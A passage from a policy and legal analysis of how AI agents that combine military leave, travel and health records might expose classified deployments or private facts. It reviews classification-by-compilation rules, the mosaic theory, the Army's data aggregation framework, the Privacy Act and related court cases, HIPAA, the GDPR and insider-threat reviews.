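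The brigade's leave dates pose a different problem, because even an agent that only counts absences by unit could show when a unit is least ready to fight. The Army has gone to court to keep similar figures secret.

Under the manual, officials should avoid classifying a compilation merely because it puts a lot of information in one place, unless they can describe the damage. The compilation has to reveal something new. An agent's access to 4,000 complete leave histories therefore doesn't by itself justify classifying them.

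A combination that does not meet the test for classification may still be controlled unclassified information (CUI). Under the manual, a classification guide, the document in which officials record what is classified, may need protection as CUI even if it is unclassified, because of what its entries reveal together. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a training document, warns staff that unclassified data may become more sensitive, or even classified, when aggregated.

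The rule also applies to classified records. Several Secret items can together become Top Secret, which will matter if the department puts AI models on its secret networks as planned.

### Who may decide

Only an original classification authority can decide whether a combination of unclassified records should be classified. This is a senior official whom the defence secretary, the under secretary for intelligence and security, or the secretary of a military department has authorised in writing to make the initial decision to classify information. The authority belongs to the position, and the manual limits it to as few officials as possible. Holders must complete training every year, and those who miss it lose the authority until they complete it.

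The official must first find out whether someone else has already classified the same compilation. The decision then goes into a classification guide, with the level and duration of classification, and has to be specific enough for other people to apply. For example, an entry might classify any set of leave and travel records that shows three or more members of a named unit leaving for the same place in the same week. An entry that reads "personnel data, when aggregated" would be too vague to apply.

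Everyone else applies those decisions, under rules in the first volume of the Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), or DoDM 5200.01. A January 2025 revision moved the rules on original decisions from that volume to DoDM 5200.45. Any cleared employee who writes something new from classified material must carry over its classification, using a classification guide or the markings on the sources. They may not rely on memory or on general rules about what is usually classified.

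So if the official in charge of an agent suspects that leave and travel records together reveal a deployment, they can't classify the combination, but they can send it to a classification authority and tentatively mark the supporting documents as classified. Staff must protect those documents at that level until the final decision, which is due within 180 days of the first draft. An agent could make the same combination many times in that period.

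Neither manual gives an agent any power to classify. If an agent drafts a document, the official who signs or approves it presumably has the main responsibility for its markings, as with any other draft.

There is little guidance written specifically for AI. The 2025 manual has a long list of questions for officials deciding what to classify, including whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence", but the list is mostly about weapons and technology. ISOO's notice *Responsible Use of Classified National Security Information and Controlled Unclassified Information* (March 2026) applies the existing rules to AI systems and bars staff from entering classified information or CUI into systems that don't meet the standards for it. It does not discuss compilation. An official therefore has to apply a rule written for documents to a system that combines records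 as it works.

### If the whole is secret, must one of the parts be?

Some classification experts think that officials should never need section 1.7(e). Arvin Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) makes the fullest case for this view. Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, and drew on the atomic-energy programme's principle that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If the whole is secret, at least one part must be secret too, or anyone could collect the parts and reconstruct it. The Atomic Energy Commission had stated in 1958, "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified."

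Quist accepted that harmless-looking items can reveal a secret together, but he thought that when they do, somebody has misclassified the items. His solution was to find and classify the items that give the secret away. Classifying only the finished compilation is expensive and achieves nothing if an adversary can make another one. It also damages the credibility of the classification system, because staff see officials trying to protect what anyone can find out.

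He also argued from arithmetic that if releasing a Confidential item does one unit of damage and releasing an unclassified item does none, then releasing any number of unclassified items still does none. This is unconvincing because it assumes that the damage from a combination is the sum of the damage from each item. One digit of a four-digit door code is nearly useless, but all four together open the door. Quist could reply that one of the digits should then be secret, but that reply repeats the puzzle argument and doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

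The missile silo puzzle is a better argument against classifying by quantity. Quist's later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a book chapter, takes it from a 1982 article. If the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, it is unclear whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 is classified. Guides for communications equipment had the same problem because they classified any "substantially complete" list of certain items. A clerk had to decide whether that meant 75% or 99%, but clerks have no authority to make original classification decisions.

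In 1959, the Atomic Energy Commission addressed the problem of shipping and production records that might individually show too little to matter but in large numbers revealed an important total. Its solution was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. For the silos, the same approach would mean keeping some locations secret instead of deciding how many locations a list can contain before it becomes secret.

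Part of the disagreement is about what "compilation" means. Quist used the word for an orderly arrangement of existing facts to which the compiler adds nothing. He accepted that officials may classify an association between two unclassified facts, and the executive order also refers to an "association or relationship". The 2025 manual gives the example of an ordinary frequency-control circuit that is unclassified, but whose use in a particular weapon may reveal something secret. Quist would agree, and would presumably also let officials classify the link between a soldier's name and a secret unit.

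The two sides still disagree about the twelve linguists. No single record connects them to a mission, but a reader can infer the mission from their leave, travel and allowances. Under section 1.7(e), an official could classify the set and leave each record unclassified. Quist's rule would require the official to classify some of the records themselves, such as the travel orders that show the airfield.

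Quist's solution works well when there is a key record. It becomes burdensome when many records point to the same secret, as the KGB's indicators of CIA employment did. The rule also requires classifiers to foresee every inference, because Quist wanted them to assume an expert reader who knows everything already released as unclassified. That was demanding for reports on nuclear technology, and it is unrealistic for personnel records spread over many systems.

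### What the courts accepted

The Defense Department's practice had critics inside the government long before Quist. In 1956 a committee set up by the defence secretary and led by C. A. Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, cited the classification of compilations as an "attempt to do the impossible". Its other four members were senior retired officers, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, so they were unlikely to underrate the need for secrecy.

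American courts have mostly sided with the department, although Quist, who opposes the practice, finds their reasoning narrower than the results suggest. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. The Army refused, even though a single unit's ratings were unclassified under its own regulation. A district court ordered the ratings released, partly because different people could request them one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such requests early and refused them.

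The appeals court reversed the decision. Three generals had sworn that the Army had always treated the ratings as classified, and judges usually defer to an agency about its own regulations. The court also accepted that the full set had an "added factor" of sensitivity because it revealed the Army's combat potential. Quist objected that combat potential was not an added factor, since a reader could deduce it from the ratings. That objection has less force under section 1.7(e), where the only question is whether the individual items already reveal the association, because one unit's rating does not reveal the strength of the whole Army.

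Soon after the Army used the compilation argument to refuse the request, it also changed its regulation to make each unit's rating Confidential, which Quist's rule would have required from the start.

*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) concerned bulletins that listed the department's technical reports. The department had classified the bulletins because the entries together showed the direction of its research. The appeals court accepted that argument in principle but sent the case back for more facts, such as whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue that public libraries held. The department had stopped publishing the bulletins by the time the lower court reconsidered the case and refused to order the release of the remaining information.

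For any compilation, it is useful to ask whether an outsider can already get most of the records in it. If so, classifying the compilation achieves little.

A 1978 case showed that the order of records can matter as much as their content. The National Security Council refused to release a list of its study memoranda, including those with unclassified titles, because the list would show foreign analysts what worried the president and when. The court agreed, but left open a future request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Order and timing can also be revealing in personnel records. The intervals between the lieutenant colonel's appointments suggest chemotherapy, so a count of appointments without dates would reveal much less.

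All these cases were about what the government could withhold from the public. They establish that a compilation can be classified, but none addressed what an employee or software inside the government could combine.

### The mosaic argument and its critics

The courts' reasoning goes back to two cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the government wanted to stop a former CIA officer from publishing secrets. The court reasoned that the importance of one item may depend on knowing many others, so that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broad view. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), where opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over government surveillance, the court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous pieces. (Lawyers also use the name "mosaic theory" for a separate argument about police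 searches.)

The best-known criticism is legal scholar David Pozen's 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. Pozen accepted that adversaries can build mosaics, but objected that agencies used the theory in ways nobody could disprove, and did so more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. An agency can describe almost any harmless document as the missing piece of some unknown mosaic. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely instead of deferring to them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly complains that classification by compilation is even more subjective than ordinary classification and so is open to misuse.

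The usual defence, given in *Marchetti*, is that judges cannot see the other pieces, so they are badly placed to overrule people who can. This is a reasonable argument for some deference, but it applies equally to good and bad claims.

AI has made the threat more plausible. HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* reports on research by Simmons, who argues that AI can combine separate releases under the Freedom of Information Act into something sensitive. Requesters don't have to explain why they want the documents, and they can spread their requests over time. The district court in *Taylor* described much the same tactic, but treated it as a reason to release the ratings.

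The 2025 manual partly addresses Pozen's concern by requiring officials to describe the damage, but nobody outside the department has to agree with the description. Federal employees can challenge a classification decision, and the final appeal goes to an interagency panel. According to ISOO, that panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, including public requests as well as internal challenges, and more than half are there because an agency missed a deadline. A mistaken decision to classify could therefore last for years.

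Claims about agents and personnel records are easier to test than the ones Pozen criticised, because the department holds all the relevant records. It can give an agent the leave and travel records from past deployments and measure how often the agent identifies those deployments and how often it reports one that never happened. If capable models rarely succeed, the case for classifying the combination is weak. That result would not be conclusive, since a later model might do better.

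### When the compiler is an insider

Quist's main argument depends on an adversary being able to collect the unclassified parts. An adversary could collect report titles from a library catalogue, but leave and travel records were never public. Classifying a combination of those records could therefore keep a real secret, so the objection that it attempts the impossible is much weaker.

Classifying the combination does not remove the risk that someone will assemble it, because the separate records are still on unclassified systems, and intruders have stolen personnel records from such systems before. A thief who steals leave and travel records today could use an AI model to combine them. The classification label would not prevent this, because the thief would need only the separate records.

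This point is stronger when compiling records takes little work. Quist considered an exception for compilations that take a lot of work, because secrecy would force an adversary to repeat that work. He cited a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years to give a sense of scale. He rejected the exception, and it would now protect little in the case of personnel records, because an agent could compare them so quickly. The individual records need the protection if anyone who has them can quickly recreate the compilation.

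An agent's conclusions are easier to deal with because the two sides agree about them. Quist accepted that a compilation can be classified if the compiler adds expert judgement or new information that is itself classified. An agent does this when it uses outside knowledge to conclude that twelve linguists have left for a particular region. If a classification guide already classifies the deployment, a correct note about it would be classified too, even though every record the agent read was unclassified. The agent would have put classified information on an unclassified network. The person who asked for a training schedule might have no access to the guide and so no way to recognise the problem.

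The atomic-energy programme also considered protecting whole files. In a 1950 letter, the Atomic Energy Commission told a contractor to give a file Top Secret protection if someone could work out Top Secret information by combining the Secret documents in it. Quist quoted this as an example of improper classification. It may still be the most useful of the old ideas for agents, because the records an agent can reach are in effect one large file, and the risk depends on what a reader could work out from all of them together.

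The Army already examines what its data reveals when combined, through an initiative called Army-Wide Capabilities Protection that brings together specialists in security, business operations and access. Kuhl and colleagues, who work in Army finance, argue against classifying everything. Their division instead moves selected organisations from unclassified to classified systems as needed. By mid-2024 it had held 30 training sessions and increased protection for more than 100 fund centres, 20 commands and 700 users. It had also developed a way to stop sensitive data from spilling between systems at different classification levels, including the Army's personnel and pay system.

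Moving a unit's records to a classified system can itself reveal secret work. If the unit's travel claims disappear from the unclassified system in March, a reader may conclude that it has started such work. An embassy employee with no background check on file can stand out in the same way. Also moving the records of some units that do no secret work, or moving whole categories of units at once, would probably help, but both cost more.

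For a secret deployment, it is usually better to start with Quist's approach of finding the key record and protecting it. Classifying the combination makes more sense when no single record is key, or when classifying the records would prevent the staff who process them from doing their jobs.

### The Army's six steps for a leave-and-travel agent

The U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework*, a memorandum from its chief information officer dated 28 January 2025, sets out a procedure for reviewing combined data. The framework applies across the Army whenever aggregation may be a concern, such as when an office joins two data products or builds a new system. It covers privacy and other risks as well as classification.

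Suppose a headquarters wants an agent to read leave and travel records and warn managers about clashing absences. The office that is combining the data would lead the review:

1. Identify the risks. The office lists the records, their sensitivity and what it plans to do with them. It consults the owners of both systems, security staff, the Army's privacy office and anyone else with a stake. For this agent, the list of risks should include medical treatment, affairs and secret deployments. The office must also tell the relevant classification authority if a guide may need a new entry.
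2. Assess them. The office ranks the risks by likelihood and impact, and asks the managers what they need. If they only need to know who is away, the agent has no reason to read destinations. The office also checks whether scheduling is an authorised use of the travel data.
3. Decide how sensitive the combination is. The office sets a minimum level of protection for the two kinds of record together. If the privacy office and the security staff disagree, the dispute goes to the Army Data Board, the capabilities protection initiative, or both.
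4. Check the plan again. The office compares the agent's planned work with those protections and writes a data protection agreement, which the managers of the leave and travel data should coordinate. The agreement covers aggregation, the impact level, and whether outside organisations may receive the data.
5. Put the protections in place and document them. If the agreement excludes destinations, somebody has to remove them from what the agent can read.
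6. Monitor the protections and certify every year that they work. If they do not, the office goes back to the first step.

This procedure is sensible, mainly because it makes someone consider the combination before it exists. One weakness is that the office that wants the combination runs the review, although the other offices can escalate a dispute. The agreement in the fourth step may be the part most likely to be missing in practice, as similar agreements were for some of Advana's data sources.

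The framework also offers a short cut, which lets a system's owner comply by certifying each year that the system has a current authority to operate (the formal approval to run it), that the approval process considered the aims of all six steps, and that controls protect the data. This saves work for systems already thoroughly reviewed. But the owners of the leave and travel systems could each certify their own system in good faith without anyone having examined the two together.

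The memorandum was to be rewritten every year, so an office should ask the Army's chief information officer for the current version before relying on these steps.

### Combinations nobody planned

The six steps work best when an office knows in advance which data it will join. Much of the review depends on data models, business processes and workflows for "planned data products". A dashboard that shows leave beside travel has all of these, and it makes the same join every time.

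An agent may combine records in ways nobody planned. For example, the headquarters could approve its agent to find clashing absences, and a manager could then ask it why three people had missed a language course. To answer, the agent might compare their leave and travel with their qualifications and recent changes in pay. Nobody would have reviewed that combination, and it may exist only for the few seconds the agent takes to write its answer. The framework's broad wording arguably covers this case, but the office would have had no planned combination to put through the six steps.

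The simplest adaptation is to treat all the records the agent can reach as the planned data product. The office can't examine every combination, but it can estimate whether the records would reveal a particular fact it wants to protect, such as a deployment. A classification authority could use the same estimate to write a specific entry in a classification guide.

The annual review would also be too infrequent. The information an agent can get changes when somebody connects another system, turns on its memory or lets it question another agent, and a new model may draw inferences that the old one missed. The office should return to the first step after any of these changes.

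## Deciding whether combining the records is lawful

A combination that does not qualify for classification by compilation can still be illegal. In the United States, the main law is the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what federal agencies can do with records about individuals. Most of the Act deals with records one at a time. Only its computer-matching rules specifically address combining records, and they have broad exceptions.

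### Does somebody need each record?

The Act forbids an agency to disclose a record about a person without their written consent unless an exception applies. The exception for disclosure within an agency, 5 U.S.C. 552a(b)(1), covers officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". This is stricter than the "lawful government purpose" that justifies sharing CUI, because the reader has to need the particular record. The exposure column of an inventory shows what an agent can read but does not need for its task, so it is close to a list of records that the exception does not cover.

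The Department of Defense's privacy regulations have long treated the whole department as one agency for this purpose. An Army office can therefore receive records from a defense-wide travel system under the same exception, so the boundaries between the services add little protection.

Under the statute's wording, an agent can't have such a need, because software is neither an officer nor an employee. No court appears to have ruled on this. The natural reading is that a person needs the record and uses the agent to read it. If so, an agent that answers a pay clerk's question relies on the pay clerk's need, and giving the same answer to a supply clerk may be unlawful. An agent that goes through everyone's files overnight without being asked is harder to justify, because somebody would have to name the duty that requires it.

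### How courts applied the test in 2025 and 2026

The closest cases involve people, not AI. Starting in January 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration initiative, gained access to personnel and benefits databases across the government. They had a general mandate and could read many systems, like an AI agent with broad permissions.

The clearest ruling concerns OPM, the central personnel agency. The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) reports that Judge Denise Cote held on 20 October 2026 that OPM's grants of access broke two provisions of the Act, one on disclosure and one on security. Twenty people had administrator-level permissions without having completed the required privacy training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). The government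 said they were modernising its systems. But Rogelberg's Fortune article *Judge* (2026) reports that earlier modernisation projects had not needed such data, and that the government never connected the access to these people's duties. Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), written for an organisation that represents the plaintiffs, quotes Cote as finding "no support" in the record for the idea that modernisation had prompted the access.

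The government also argued that OPM had found no evidence of anyone extracting the plaintiffs' data or sharing it improperly, but Cote still ruled the grants of access unlawful. An office therefore can't safely defend an agent's wide permissions by showing that the agent seldom used them. Good written procedures may not be a defense either. In an earlier ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*, Cote said the issue was whether OPM had broken the law "in spite of its procedures".

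Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. In a motion published by EFF (2026), the plaintiffs asked for an order barring disclosures of records that are justified by a "need to be prepared" for future events. Many agents have permissions that rest on this justification, since an office connects them to several systems in case somebody asks a question that requires one of them.

In a similar case, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was more cautious. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) considered DOGE's access to systems at the health and labour departments. Both departments said the president's executive orders made it obvious why staff needed the systems, so they had not always asked. Bates compared the dates and found that the health department had opened 13 sensitive systems before the first order that told DOGE staff to review spending for waste and fraud,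 even though the department later gave that review as its reason.

Some of the reasons also did not fit the data. The health department said one man needed a database of unaccompanied migrant children to check payments to the adults sponsoring them. But the government's handbook makes sponsors responsible for supporting the children, and the department's published description of the database lists no payment data. The equivalent test for an agent would be whether the fields it can read could answer its assigned question.

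Bates still refused to rule for either side. He thought the departments most likely had no evidence that the access was for software modernisation, but that they might yet produce some. He also left open whether the DOGE staff counted as employees of the departments. That depends on who actually directs their work, and one staff member held eight appointments at once. The same question could arise for a vendor's engineer who maintains AI agents for several agencies.

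The government has won most of the disputes over emergency orders. Education Week (2025) reported that a Fourth Circuit appeals panel allowed DOGE access to data at the Treasury, the Education Department and OPM. In April 2026 the full court lifted limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data because the challengers had not shown that they would probably suffer irreparable harm without the limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). MeriTalk adds that the majority deferred to the Supreme Court, which had already suspended the same limits. The limits had allowed only trained and vetted staff to access the data, and only in anonymised form.

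Those decisions concern whether a court should step in early and do not establish that the access was lawful. Later events gave the challengers some support. Government Executive (2026) reports that the government conceded in January that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed Social Security data. One had signed an agreement to share the data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results.

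Cote's ruling is one trial judge's decision, and an appeal could change it. Still, both she and Bates distrusted reasons that officials produced after granting access. Before connecting an agent, an office that wants to rely on the exception should write down each record system and field the agent needs and the duty that requires it.

### Which joins count as computer matching

In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), investigators had compared a list of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security's disability files. They found a pilot who had told one agency, but not the other, that he had HIV. A trial court found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act by sharing his records, but the Supreme Court held that he could not recover money for emotional distress, the only harm he claimed. People whose secrets come out this way may get no money even if a court finds that an agency broke the law, so the controls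 that apply before records are combined matter more.

Congress added controls on computerised record matching in 1988. They apply to a "matching program", which includes any computerised comparison of two or more automated federal personnel or payroll systems. "Federal personnel" includes members of the armed forces. An agency needs a written agreement before it starts a matching programme with another agency, and the agreement must state the programme's purpose, legal authority and expected results. A data integrity board of senior officials has to approve the agreement, which lasts up to 18 months and can be renewed for another year. Before taking action against a person, the agency must also independently verify what it finds and give the person notice and a chance to contest it.

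At first sight, these rules cover an agent that reads leave and travel records together. The exceptions remove most of what it does:

| Join | Purpose | Do the matching rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave and travel | Finding dates for an exercise | Probably not, because this is routine administration |
| Leave and travel | Disciplining people who claimed expenses while on leave | Probably |
| Leave and travel, counted by unit without names | Planning staffing | No, because the output is aggregate statistics |
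| Pay and court debts | Background checks for security clearances | No |
| Travel and foreign contacts | Counterintelligence | No |

The exception for routine administration, and another for joins that use only one agency's records, apply only if the purpose is not to take adverse action against federal personnel. A search for sick officers so that a commander can pass them over would probably not meet that condition, but a search for dates when officers are free would, even if the agent also found records of an illness.

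The largest gap is that the exceptions depend on why somebody ran the comparison, so they fit a payroll match with a stated aim much better than an agent that finds things by accident. If a manager then asks the agent to search again to confirm a suspicion, the purpose has changed and the office should treat the second search as a new match. It is also unclear whether looking up six named officers is a "comparison of systems", because Congress was thinking of one list run against another.

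### What commanders may know about health

The federal medical privacy rule, HIPAA, applies to records held by military hospitals and clinics. This includes the time of an appointment, even if the entry doesn't give the clinic or reason. HIPAA does not cover ordinary leave or travel records.

HIPAA's exception for the armed forces lets a clinic give commanders a service member's health information for activities the commanders consider necessary to the military mission, such as deciding whether someone is fit for a particular assignment. The exception permits the clinic to share this information but does not entitle a headquarters to browse medical files. Scheduling a planning exercise is a fairly weak reason to use the exception, so an office should ask the clinic's privacy staff before connecting even a system that shows only appointment times. Once the clinic has lawfully given the information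 to a commander, HIPAA generally stops applying to that copy, although the Privacy Act may still protect it.

Mental health care has a stricter rule. Under Department of Defense Instruction 6490.08, reissued in 2023, clinicians are to presume that they should not notify a commander when a service member seeks such care. The exceptions include a serious risk of harm to someone or to the mission, admission to hospital, and entry into a formal treatment programme for substance misuse. Even then, the clinician should disclose only the minimum information.

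In the earlier example of the 400-person unit, the clinic might legitimately tell the commander about some of the eight people in treatment for alcohol dependence. It would name the right people and tell only those who needed to know. An agent that inferred treatment from leave and travel records could name the wrong people to anyone who used it. The instruction regulates what clinicians disclose, so the agent's inference probably would not violate it, but would defeat its purpose of letting people seek help without fear for their careers.

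Civilian employees have some protection against the inference itself. Disability law restricts what an employer may ask about an employee's health, and the federal equal employment agency applies that restriction to questions put to co-workers about someone's disability. A manager who asks an agent which staff seem ill is arguably doing the same thing. Discrimination law can also protect an employee whom a manager wrongly believes to be disabled. Uniformed service members do not have these protections, so the lieutenant colonel with cancer has less recourse than a civilian colleague would.

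### Whether an inferred fact is a record

The Privacy Act protects information that an agency maintains about an identified person. Its main disclosure rule applies only to records in a "system of records", from which the agency retrieves information by name or another identifier, such as a staff number. Whether this rule covers an inference therefore depends on whether the agency keeps it in such a system.

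If an agent writes "probably receiving chemotherapy" in a file that the office looks up by the officer's name, that note is a record, just as the leave entry is. The agency has to publish a notice describing the system that holds the note, and keep the note accurate enough for fair decisions. The officer can ask to see it and request a correction, although courts have been reluctant to order agencies to change opinions and judgements.

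An inference that appears in an answer on a screen and is never stored probably gets none of this. An agent's memory falls between the two. Under *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), an appeals court decision, a database is not a system of records merely because it can be searched by name. The agency has to retrieve information that way in practice. By that test, an agent's stored notes might start outside the Act and come under it once managers routinely asked the agent about people by name.

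Ogbogu (2026) argues in a student essay, *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, that American privacy law regulates discrete pieces of data and doesn't deal well with a model's ability to infer. Rights to see, correct and delete data are of little use if the model produces the sensitive fact only when somebody asks for it. Ogbogu proposes that organisations audit what their systems can infer. The criticism fits the Privacy Act well but is too strong for California, whose consumer privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information. However, the California law applies to businesses and not to the Department of Defense.

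### The European answer

European Union law protects an inferred fact much earlier. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania who had refused to file a declaration of private interests. The ethics commission would have published most of it online, including the name of his spouse or partner. Together with his own name, that name could reveal his sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive information in itself.

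The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data revealing certain sensitive facts, including health, religion and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. The EU Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers data from which someone could work out such a fact by comparison or deduction. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, it applied this rule to medicine orders, even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else, because a probable inference was enough.

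Under that reading, a European employer that combined the lieutenant colonel's leave, travel and appointments would be handling health data even if no one had yet written down that the officer had cancer. In the United States, that inference becomes a protected record only after someone stores it in a certain kind of file.

The European approach has two weaknesses. Taken literally, it could make nearly everything sensitive, since even a day's leave on a religious holiday suggests a faith. It also protects only the facts on the GDPR's list. An affair is probably covered as part of a person's sex life, but a debt or a secret assignment is not. The GDPR does not apply to national security activities, so a European defence ministry would first have to establish which of its personnel systems the GDPR covers.

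In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws, known as the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft could have reversed the 2022 ruling by limiting the special protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, but the Commission dropped that change from the published proposal. The proposal would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. It would also narrow the definition of personal data for organisations that cannot identify the people concerned, but that would rarely help an employer reading files with names on them. Lawmakers can amend the proposal, so a European office should check the current text.

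### Practical obscurity

American law recognises that a compilation can be more private than its parts, but mainly when an outsider asks for it. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for the rap sheet, or summary of criminal history, of a businessman whose company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people, and many of the entries were already public in some courthouse or police station.

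The Supreme Court let the FBI refuse to release a person's rap sheet. It found a "vast difference" between records that someone could find by searching diligently across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It called the protection that records have when they are scattered "practical obscurity". Leave and travel records lose this protection when an agent makes them easy to compare.

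The Court took a similar view of personnel data in *Department of Defense v. FLRA* (1994), when unions asked for the home addresses of federal employees. Many of the addresses were in telephone directories, but the employees still had a privacy interest in them, and the agencies could withhold the list.

Both cases were about releasing information under the Freedom of Information Act. An office could cite them to refuse a journalist who asked for a dossier that an AI agent had compiled on an officer. Neither case limits what the office may compile for itself, and in the 1989 case the FBI kept its rap sheets.

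### The mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Traditionally, courts examined each step of an investigation separately. Following a car on a public road was not a search, because anyone could see the car, so following it for a month was not a search either.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the appeals court in Washington rejected that reasoning. Police had attached a GPS tracker to the car of a suspected drug dealer, Antoine Jones, and followed it day and night for four weeks. The court held that this was a search because a person's journeys reveal more together than they do separately. Someone who knows all of them can work out whether that person is a heavy drinker, an unfaithful husband or an outpatient having medical treatment. The court cited the *Reporters Committee* case and the mosaic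 argument that the government itself uses to keep secrets.

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority decided it on the narrower ground that the police had physically interfered with the car. But five justices, in separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking could be a search even without that interference.

The law professor Orin Kerr made the best-known objection in a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. Courts had previously evaluated each step of an investigation individually, according to the abstract on pogowasright.org (2012). Kerr argued that if courts judged the steps together, nobody could say when a mosaic begins. Before acting, the police would need to know how many days of surveillance a judge would consider too many, whether the judge would add camera footage to phone records, and whether the count would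 start again after a break.

Justice Samuel Alito had replied in *Jones* that four weeks was clearly too long, so the Court did not need to find the exact point. That settles an extreme case but gives little guidance for later ones. Other scholars proposed fixed time limits set by statute, or rules based on what a surveillance technology makes possible instead of how much data the police collect in a particular case.

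The U.S. Supreme Court has since moved towards the last of these. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a suspect's phone location records. The Court left open whether a shorter period would also count, and answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained data from Google about phones near the bank, including two hours of movements by Okello Chatrie, whom they later charged.

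The government argued that two hours of a person's movements reveal little, and that one stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected this because even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and the police could choose the two hours they wanted from a store of everyone's movements. The Court also saw the difficulty of setting a cutoff as a weakness in the government's position. Kagan asked whether, if six hours were exempt, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

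Kerr had supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026). He later called the decision surprising and expansive in *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. The police had a warrant, so the Court did not decide whether the search of Chatrie's data was reasonable and sent that question back to the appeals court.

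*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. That seems right for phone location data, where courts no longer have to count days if two hours are enough. But the decision does not answer Kerr's question for records that are individually unprotected. Nobody can say how many leave entries and travel claims would make a constitutional mosaic, and no court has had to decide.

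These cases concern government searches and give little direct protection against an employer that reads its own files. The Fourth Amendment applies to the Department of Defense because it is part of the government. But the department created its own leave and travel records to run the organisation, and reading them is very different from demanding a customer's location from Google. The Supreme Court also gives public employers more freedom to search than it gives the police. Under *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), they can search an employee's office for work-related reasons without a warrant if the search is reasonable.

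The Constitution would matter more if an office gave the agent data from outside its own files. In *Cunningham v. New York State Department of Labor* (2013), a state agency put a GPS tracker on an employee's personal car because it suspected him of falsifying his time sheets. New York's highest court held that the agency did not need a warrant to investigate misconduct at work, but found the search unreasonable because the tracker also recorded his evenings, weekends and a family holiday.

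## When combining personnel records is the purpose

Some defence offices exist to combine personnel records. Insider-threat programmes look for people who might use their authorised access to harm national security. The official definition, which GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015) quotes, includes people who do so "wittingly or unwittingly". Continuous vetting checks people in trusted jobs for new problems, such as arrests or debts. Both combine records from separate offices. Much of the argument for them comes from two shootings on American military bases.

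### What the reviews of two shootings found

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013) describes what different organisations already knew about him:

| Warning sign | Who knew | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest in 2004 for shooting out a car's tyres | Seattle police | Background investigators never got the police report, and Alexis told them he had deflated the tyres |
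| Unpaid debts | The Navy's clearance office | It granted a clearance in 2008 on condition that he dealt with them, but had no way to check |
| Two more arrests, one involving a gun, and a formal punishment | His Navy command | It did not enter them in the clearance database because his job involved no classified material |
| Erratic behaviour in August 2013 | His employer | It suspended his access for a while but did not report why |

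The reviewers concluded that these events gave little warning individually but together formed a disturbing pattern. This is also the mosaic effect, but here the harm came when nobody combined the information. When asked why the Navy had not reported the arrests, one official replied, "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt."

It is less clear that a complete file would have saved anyone. The Star Tribune's *Pentagon must beef up internal security* (2014) reports that reviewers thought the shooting could have been prevented if the employer had told the Navy about its problems with Alexis. The internal reviewers, however, did not know whether a report in August would have led to help by September, and they wrote that the clearance process is not designed to prevent this kind of violence. Some of the records were also hard to get. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Slipping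 Through the Cracks* (2014), Seattle was on a list of 450 police departments that did not cooperate with federal background investigators.

The earlier shooting was at Fort Hood, Texas, where Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people in November 2009. The Department of Defense's *DoD Independent Review Related to Fort Hood* found that commanders had no well-integrated way to gather and evaluate behavioural warning signs. It also criticised offices for putting protecting "their" information ahead of sharing it with commanders.

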